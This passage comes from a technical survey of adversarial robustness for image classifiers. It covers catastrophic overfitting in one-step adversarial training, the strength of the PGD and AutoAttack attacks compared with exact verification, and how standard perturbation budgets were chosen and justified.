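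Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training with ten-step PGD and then pushing every perturbation to a corner. The network reached 50.6% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so corners are not the problem. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter. With n pixel values and a step size α between 0 and 2ε, its ℓ2 length is on average at most

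√n · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

At α = 1.25ε, this is about 0.89ε√n, the length of a plain FGSM perturbation with a step of 7/255. At α = 2ε, every pixel reaches the edge of the ball whatever its starting point, and the length is the full ε√n. This explains why training with steps of 16/255 collapsed despite the random start. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts. (They stopped both runs early, before any collapse.)

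A shorter perturbation stays closer to the image, where the linear approximation is more accurate, but the model still fails at a larger budget. In one set of experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and random starts extended this to 9/255, but accuracy was zero at 10/255.

GradAlign therefore tries to preserve the linearity itself. It adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low gradient alignment, which is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. Alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear there, and it drops sharply during the collapse. GradAlign prevented collapse even at large budgets, but it is slow because it differentiates through the gradients. On Tiny ImageNet, it took longer than the multi-step training it was meant to replace.

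### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Low gradient alignment describes the collapsed state better than it explains how a network reaches it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to features that several classes share. After the collapse, a measure of how much the network uses these features fell to a very low value. The drop could as easily be a consequence of the collapse as its cause, since a network that is in effect training on clean images would probably change its features.

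Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapsed network to a backdoored network, which gives a fixed answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger pattern. They report that perturbations act as weak triggers that distinguish the classes after the collapse. This is close to the 2016 explanation of label leaking. The backdoor comparison also suggests repairing a collapsed network with methods that remove backdoors, such as fine-tuning it, reinitialising some of its weights or limiting unusually large weights.

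Pan instead compared the network's current weights with their moving average over recent batches, which changes more slowly, and tested networks at points on the straight line between the two. Along each line that ended in a collapsed network, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. He concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so nothing corrects the drift.

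The path may be less flat than the 7.5% change in loss suggests. Pan's set-up uses strong label smoothing, which trains the network towards spread-out probabilities instead of complete certainty. With ten classes, this keeps the loss above about 1.4 however well the network does, and even guessing gives 2.3. If the loss is around 1.9, a 7.5% change is about 0.14, or a sixth of the distance between perfect training and even guessing. The drift is also a better explanation for why the network doesn't recover than for why it collapses. The bending of the loss that Tramèr and colleagues described is still the most direct explanation for the collapse.

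### Does one-step training now match multi-step training?

A claimed fix is not convincing until someone has tested it with a strong iterative attack. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) retested ATDA, a published one-step method, on MNIST in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*. With a lower learning rate than the original, its accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.0% under FGSM but fell from 54.8% to 1.2% under PGD.

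Pan and Yao (2026) make a much fairer comparison in *FastAT Benchmark*. They used more than twenty methods to train the same small networks, with the same schedule and data, and tested the results with AutoAttack. The table shows some of their results for a budget of 8/255, plus those of Pan's later method. Times are for CIFAR-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time (minutes) |
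|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| FGSM from a random point | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

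N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise, which may lie outside the ball. LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Pan's method combines two penalties of that kind. As a safeguard, it also tests the network with ten-step PGD after each epoch and resets the weights to their moving average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far.

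On these datasets, the best one-step methods match standard multi-step training with roughly 40% to 55% of the computation. However, the benchmark also uses ten-step PGD after every epoch to choose which version of each network to keep, so these methods are not purely one-step. This selection is why plain FGSM scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10 instead of zero.

Results also vary between training runs. Across three runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 5.3 points for random starts and 25.3 for a method called ELLE. Pan's method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the safeguard and in none of four with it, though he notes that the latter result is still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The outcome can also depend on the safeguard's threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset an epoch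 later and led to 7.9%. The safeguard does not work for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the drift, because the moving average eventually drifts as well.

The multi-step baseline is also not the best that multi-step training can do. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the usual loss on attacked images with an upper bound on it:

L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂²,

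where z and z′ are the network's scores for the clean and attacked image, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Minimising the bound lowers the clean loss and also limits how far the attack can move the scores. In their tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised N-FGSM's AutoAttack accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0% and its training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. It also raised ten-step PGD training from 48.3% to 49.9%, at 2.64 hours. The best one-step result was 48.6%, so multi-step training kept a lead of over a point when it got the same improvement. With random-start FGSM, the new loss *lowered* accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5%.

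All these comparisons stop at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255. Random-start FGSM, stopped before its collapse, reached 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for ten-step training. GradAlign came close to ten-step training but needed much more computation than plain FGSM. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge Aranda, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced N-FGSM, reports that the method also avoids collapse at large budgets. Matching multi-step training at 8/255 is weak evidence that a method would match it at 16/255, since random-start FGSM worked at 9/255 and failed completely at 10/255.

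## How close do iterative attacks come to the worst case?

The comparisons above use PGD or AutoAttack to judge defences, so they are only as reliable as those attacks. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, plain PGD overestimates robust accuracy by a few points, while AutoAttack comes within about one point of the strongest known combination of attacks. Exact verification, which is possible only for small networks, suggests the best attacks miss few vulnerable images. Large errors occur with unusual defences, where either attack can be off by more than 20 points.

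### Is PGD the strongest attack that uses only gradients?

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find inputs with a much higher loss than PGD does. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack of this kind. They compare this to cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing time.

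The main evidence in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" comes from starting PGD at 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and letting every run continue until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range without outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped on the straight line between any two of them. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, so it makes little difference which one PGD reaches.

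Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. If PGD can reach such a maximum from only one starting point in a million, 100,000 runs have a 90% chance of missing it. Regions this small are easy to imagine in high dimensions. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, a cube half as wide as the ball takes up about one part in 10²³⁶ of the ball's volume.

The experiment also measured only the cross-entropy loss. The point with the highest cross-entropy in a ball can still be correctly classified, so 100,000 runs could all end at similar loss values and miss a misclassified point that an attack using another loss would find.

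### Letting the attack choose its step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. To fix the first problem, they designed Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step as it goes:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball.
2. At each of several preset checkpoints, look at the steps taken since the last one. Progress is too slow if fewer than 75% of them raised the loss. It is also too slow if the best loss has not improved and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint.
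3. If progress is too slow, halve the step size and go back to the best point found so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals shorten so that the attack can explore the ball with large steps before using smaller ones to converge on a local maximum of the loss. If the attack halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, it shrinks from 2ε to ε/64, which at a budget of 8/255 is from 16 pixel levels to an eighth of a level. Each move also combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, which acts as momentum.

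The earlier one-pixel example shows why halving the step helps. With a fixed step of 0.08, the attack alternated between 0.08 and 0.16 and never reached the peak at 0.1. Only half of those steps raise the loss, so a checkpoint would halve the step to 0.04 and return the attack to 0.08, the better point. Ignoring momentum, the attack would then alternate between 0.08 and 0.12, which have the same loss. The next checkpoint would halve the step to 0.02, and one step from 0.08 would reach the peak.

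Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Robust accuracy averaged 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the most consistent fixed-step version. The step rule matters even less on recent robust models. Xie and colleagues, also using cross-entropy, tested 29 models and found that 100 steps of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points more than 100 steps of ordinary PGD on any of them.

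### When the loss has no gradient

The choice of loss matters more. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 200 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can make the computed gradient of the cross-entropy zero. With logits of (2, 1, 0) and the first class correct, this gradient combines the gradients of the three logits with weights of −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the logits by 200 gives (400, 200, 0), and the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers that small to zero, so all three weights become zero and PGD can't change the input.

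Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

where z_y is the correct class's logit. With its minus sign, the numerator is the margin that Robey and colleagues recommend maximising. The denominator cancels any rescaling.

| Logits | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
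| (2, 1, 0) | correct | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| (400, 200, 0) | correct | 0 | −200 | −0.5 |
| (1.2, 1.4, 0.1) | wrong | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| (240, 280, 20) | wrong | 40 | 40 | 0.15 |

Croce and Hein ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective. On a defence by Pang and colleagues (2020), Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.5% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.5% with the DLR loss.

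Across the 43 models, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy from 54.0% to 48.5%. A few defences with faulty gradients account for much of that drop, with the Pang network alone contributing about two of the 5.5 points. On models without this fault, DLR is sometimes the weaker loss. In Xie and colleagues' tests with Auto-PGD, it beat cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR models but did worse on seven of the 11 ImageNet models.

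Another remedy keeps the cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits (400, 200, 0) then become (2, 1, 0) again. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) derives a scaling factor that minimises rounding errors, and reports that the resulting loss beats cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Xie and colleagues tested an earlier version of this loss. With 100 steps of PGD, it came within 0.6 points of AutoAttack on 27 of their 29 models, but fell 4.2 points short on one ImageNet model.

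### What AutoAttack combines

No single loss or search method works on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks in AutoAttack and fixed all their settings in advance:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, aimed at the same nine classes.
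4. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 forward passes.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others. The table shows why the combination includes Square Attack, with results for four of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. The network by Xiao and colleagues (2020) had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%.

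| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

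On the Xiao network, random search reduced accuracy far more than any gradient attack, and FAB did not reduce it. Square Attack also gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on all nine MNIST models. The best gradient attack can therefore fall short of the worst case. This is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients. The accuracy of their own two networks fell only 3.0 and 1.1 points below the published figures.

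### How far published results fell

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without a random component, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. For most of the rest, it was between 1 and 6 points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

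Randomised defences need a modified version of the attack because they can label the same image differently on different runs. In three of their nine tests of such defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients before each Auto-PGD step. They left out FAB in these three because its perturbations barely cross the decision boundary, so a small random change can undo them. In the other six, they computed perturbations without averaging on a model whose randomness had little influence, and reused them on two related models. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

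The gap between PGD and AutoAttack still depends on how a network was trained. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on one-step training, reports that its method reached 51.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. That 8.9-point gap is almost twice the 4.8-point gap between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack on Gonçalves and colleagues' multi-step baseline.

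### Stronger attacks at the same budget

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) lists several successors to AutoAttack. One tunes the settings of the component attacks automatically, and another determines the number of iterations for each attack. On the usual robust models, stronger attacks reduce accuracy only slightly below what AutoAttack finds. Xie and colleagues combined their own attack with a targeted Auto-PGD, which gave accuracies 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack on all 29 models in a quarter of the running time. They then ran 17 attacks in sequence on ten CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy was 0.99 points lower than under AutoAttack on one model and at most 0.18 points lower on the other nine.

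Their probability-based loss would not help against every defence. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the targeted and untargeted cross-entropy losses, so it also vanishes for logits such as (400, 200, 0).

Some researchers now run a reduced version of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak against the models it studies, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Xie and colleagues' results also suggest that FAB adds little on such models, since it found no further errors when they ran it last in their sequence of 17. But these reductions are safe only for models without masked gradients, and an evaluator can't know in advance whether a model has them.

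### Checking attacks against exact answers

Agreement among attacks does not prove that they have found the worst case, since they may all miss the same errors. For small networks, a verifier can settle the question. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search for an adversarial input into a set of linear constraints with some on/off variables. Suppose a ReLU unit has input x, which must lie between l and u, and output y. With a variable a that is either 0 or 1, four constraints describe the unit exactly:

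y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Each ReLU unit, with input x and output y, can be described by constraints that use an on/off variable a. The constraints force y = x if a = 1 and y = 0 if a = 0. Given enough time, a solver either finds an input within the perturbation ball that produces a wrong label or proves that none exists. The number of on/off combinations doubles with each unit, but when the ball is small, most units stay on or stay off for every input in it and need no variable. For some networks, checking all 10,000 MNIST test images took about ten hours on eight processors.

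The table gives the five MNIST results for which the solver settled every image. Four of the networks were trained for the budget shown using certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding images the network misclassified without any attack.

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
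|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

PGD's estimate was within about one percentage point of the true value at the two smaller budgets but almost 10 points off at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues also ran PGD with one random start per image to see which images it missed. It nearly always succeeded when a small perturbation was enough, and failed more often as the smallest successful perturbation approached the full budget. In those cases, adversarial inputs probably occupy less of the ball, so fewer starting points lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues warn that a network could look robust under PGD just because most of its adversarial inputs lie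 near the edge of the ball.

Stronger attacks close much of this gap. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked eight small networks with AutoAttack and two targeted forms of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, then ran a verifier on the images that survived. Two networks came from the earlier verification study. On the first, a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255, the attacks found every vulnerable image, so robust accuracy was exactly 50.15%, compared with 51.77% under the original PGD. On the second, only one image in 10,000 remained undecided.

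Both of those networks were trained with certified training, which makes verification easier. The other six were adversarially trained, and for many of their images, attacks found no adversarial example but the verifier could not prove them robust. To attack these images, Zhang and colleagues searched over which ReLU units are on or off instead of over pixel values. Their method discards groups of on/off patterns that a verifier proves safe and concentrates on those with the worst bounds. The table shows four of the six networks.

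| Network | Budget | Proved robust | Survived the standard attacks | Survived the new attack too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 0.3 | 81.71% | 82.18% | 81.98% |
| MNIST, B | 0.3 | 67.46% | 73.62% | 73.30% |
| CIFAR-10, E | 2/255 | 44.35% | 53.49% | 53.43% |
| CIFAR-10, F | 2/255 | 9.00% | 21.07% | 20.81% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the "proved robust" column and the last column. That range is less than 0.3 points wide for network A but almost 12 for network F. The new attack broke only 88 of the 3,200 undecided images across the six networks, which suggests that most of the rest are robust but doesn't prove it, because the search was limited to one hour per image.

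Even when an attack's error in robust accuracy is small, its error in the size of the smallest successful perturbation can be larger. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) used AutoAttack to look for that perturbation in 120 MNIST cases and then searched for smaller ones with a verifier. The verifier found them in 53.3% of the cases, and they were 26.3% smaller on average. Attacks can also rank networks in the wrong order. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that training with stronger perturbations raised verified accuracy at the smallest budget but lowered accuracy under PGD.

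Exact results are also limited because they describe idealised arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents purpose-built MNIST networks that score 98.11% at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. The verifiers tested did not cover all the ways such a network can behave once deployed.

### Defences that need their own attack

AutoAttack assumes that a classifier's highest logit is its answer. Some recent defences break this assumption by adding a "dummy" class for each real one. They train the classifier to favour the correct class's dummy when an image has been attacked, and at test time they map dummy labels back to the real classes.

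Suppose such a defence has three real classes, and an image of the first produces real scores of (1, 0.5, 0) and dummy scores of (2, 0, 0). The first dummy has the highest score and counts as the first class, so the final answer is correct. By the usual margin, however, the attack has already succeeded, because the dummy's score is higher than the correct class's real score. The attack's gradient keeps pushing the image towards that dummy, which doesn't change the final answer. To cause a real error, the attack must raise another class's real or dummy score above both of the first class's scores.

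*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy class together, adjusting the weight on each as it runs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%. For a version of the defence based on PGD training, 100 steps of DAWA left 35.60% accuracy, compared with 56.80% under the full AutoAttack, so knowing how the defence worked helped far more than extra computation.

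Attacks without gradients can also need tailoring to the defence. The AAA-sine defence alters a model's output scores to mislead attackers who can see only those scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a simple countermeasure that lowers the attack's objective until progress stalls and then raises it. This cut the defended model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Designing such attacks takes expert effort for each new defence, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do the work instead. A model must write an attack that produces 1,000 perturbed images within the permitted budget, and its score depends on how far the attack lowers the defence's accuracy, which averages 85.8% on unaltered images. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as a conclusive one.

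## How is the size of the budget chosen?

AutoAttack tests a model at one budget, so its result depends on the budget chosen. Nearly every defence looks robust at a very small budget, while a very large one lets the attacker change what the picture shows, in which case a different prediction may be correct. Researchers mostly copy their budgets from earlier papers, and the arguments for the original values are weaker than the wide use of those values suggests.

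### Where the standard budgets came from

| Images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 0.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet, usually 224 × 224 colour | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the norm ball to contain images that look alike, but gave no reason for choosing these specific values.

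The difficulty of training seems to have determined the choice of budget on ImageNet. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), which presented a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, reported that robust training is difficult at large budgets. It tested its method at budgets from 2/255 to 7/255 and compared it with PGD training at 4/255. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) adopted the same settings, including 4/255, but the main experiments in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) use 8/255.

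RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, and budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. It describes these thresholds as "established in the literature". A standard ℓ1 test came later, in a 2021 paper by Croce and Hein that extended AutoAttack to that norm and used a budget of 12 for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Frontiers* uses 3.0 and 40 as its reference budgets for ImageNet.

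Vision-language models, which take both images and text, are tested at similar sizes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses 4/255 and 8/255. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses several budgets, including 0.05, which is 12.75/255.

Two defences must be tested at the same budget for a fair comparison, which is a good reason to copy a budget from earlier work. But copying a budget doesn't show that it was sensible in the first place. Sometimes a budget is chosen because it makes measurement easier. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested CIFAR-10 networks at larger ℓ2 budgets than the 0.1 used in training, because the known upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy were close together there.

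### The precision of a pixel

The oldest argument for a particular budget size comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so it cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. They argue that a classifier should not change its output when a perturbation changes every value by less than that, because the camera or file format would have discarded the difference.

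This argument justifies a budget of up to one level, but not 8/255 (eight levels) or 0.3 (more than 76 levels). Their separate argument for MNIST, that nearly all its pixels are black or white, does justify 0.3. At that budget, a black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7, which leaves a gap of 0.4. The gap closes at a budget of 0.5, and Mądry and colleagues use this limit to question a paper by Shaham and colleagues that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

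A budget of 1/255 or 2/255 is often enough to break an undefended model. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 200 species of birds, and AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced its accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.7% to 39.2% at 1/255 and to 6.5% at 2/255. Larger budgets are useful mainly for testing models trained to resist attack.

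### What people notice

In their 2016 ImageNet work, Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. They said, without testing this, that people see such perturbations only as slight noise, if at all. They also said that attacks within this limit already fooled the model on many images.

Redgrave and Czajka tested whether people notice adversarial perturbations, using 330 participants and bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions (unaltered and attacked with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255) and judged whether each of the 50 pictures had been altered. Participants did poorly at the smallest budgets. They noticed the perturbation more often than not at 4/255, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

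This suggests that 16/255 is far from invisible, but the conditions favoured detection. The participants had seen examples of attacked images, knew what to look for, and met the same photograph several times. People who aren't looking for noise would presumably miss more of it. That may be why *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* can call an image attacked at 0.05 "visually indistinguishable" from the original, although 0.05 is well above the budget that Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually noticed. (The attack changed the model's answer from "a military tank" to "an ambulance".)

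No single budget can separate the perturbations people notice from those they don't. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that whether people notice a perturbation depends on how long they look and how much they care. Norms are also a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but produces a large perturbation under every ℓₚ norm, and two perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm can look completely different.

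### How far apart are the classes?

A budget is also too large if the balls around a cat image and a dog image overlap, because no classifier can then be right about every input in both balls. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, therefore measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels. Balls around differently labelled training images cannot overlap if their radius is less than half that distance.

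| Dataset | Budget they list as typical | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (about 8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) |

Three of the 73,257 images in SVHN were excluded: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Three duplicate pairs and two noisy images were excluded from Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

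Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists for data separated in this way. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input the class of the nearest image. When an attacker moves an image by less than r, it remains less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. By this criterion, 0.3 is an acceptable budget for MNIST, but 0.4, the largest budget in Tjeng and colleagues' exact tests, is not.

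However, the test is too lenient to justify a budget. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that it only rules out *known* images of another class within the radius. The ball around a picture of a cat may still contain something that looks like a dog, even if no such picture is in the dataset. A large separation is also unsurprising, because the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ a lot in at least one of thousands of values.

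### When the attack changes the picture

A better test is to show people attacked images and ask what is in them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this with the CIFAR-10 test set in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

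On average, the three people got about 64% of these images right. If we assume they would have got all the others right, human accuracy on the attacked test set is about 90%. The team counted an image as still valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label or one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

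These results conflict with the usual assumption, which Croce and colleagues state for RobustBench, that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. They also show that the distance between classes is little guarantee that labels stay the same, since by that measure CIFAR-10 labels should not change for perturbations up to 27/255. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

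The three raters did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the images, so the attack caused most of their errors. However, they were a small sample from one research team, and some of the images were hard to begin with. The choice of network probably also affects how easily an attack fools people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) in which perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than those computed on ordinary ones. Attacks with the same budget may therefore fool people more often as defences improve.

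### Converting between norms

An ℓ∞ perturbation that moves all n pixel values by the full ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√n and an ℓ1 length of εn. Here n is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Its ℓ2 length when fully used | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Standard ℓ2 budget | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Its ℓ1 length when fully used | 96 | 2,361 |
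| Standard ℓ1 budget | 12 | 40 |

The ℓ∞ budgets seem to allow much larger perturbations, but only when the change is spread over the whole image. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half its range, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, and an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker switch twelve values from black to white. Neither kind of ball therefore contains the other. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) shows that this holds for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ when the ℓ1 budget is between ε and εn, where ε is the ℓ∞ budget. Both standard pairs of budgets are well within this range.

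ℓ0 is simpler. As *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, the ℓ0 ball lies inside the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. A model that withstands every ℓ1 perturbation of size 12 therefore withstands any change to twelve pixel values.

Giving the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls equal volume doesn't make their budgets equivalent either. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the fraction of their volume that two such balls share approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball with the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of about 0.84. A random point in the ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ2 norm very close to 1.00, so almost all of the ℓ∞ ball lies outside the ℓ2 ball.

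ℓ2 length is also a poor measure of how much a perturbation changes what people see. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 8.4, and people can usually still read the digit. Yet Mądry and colleagues found that ℓ2 perturbations of length 4.5 could confuse people, presumably because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few strokes.

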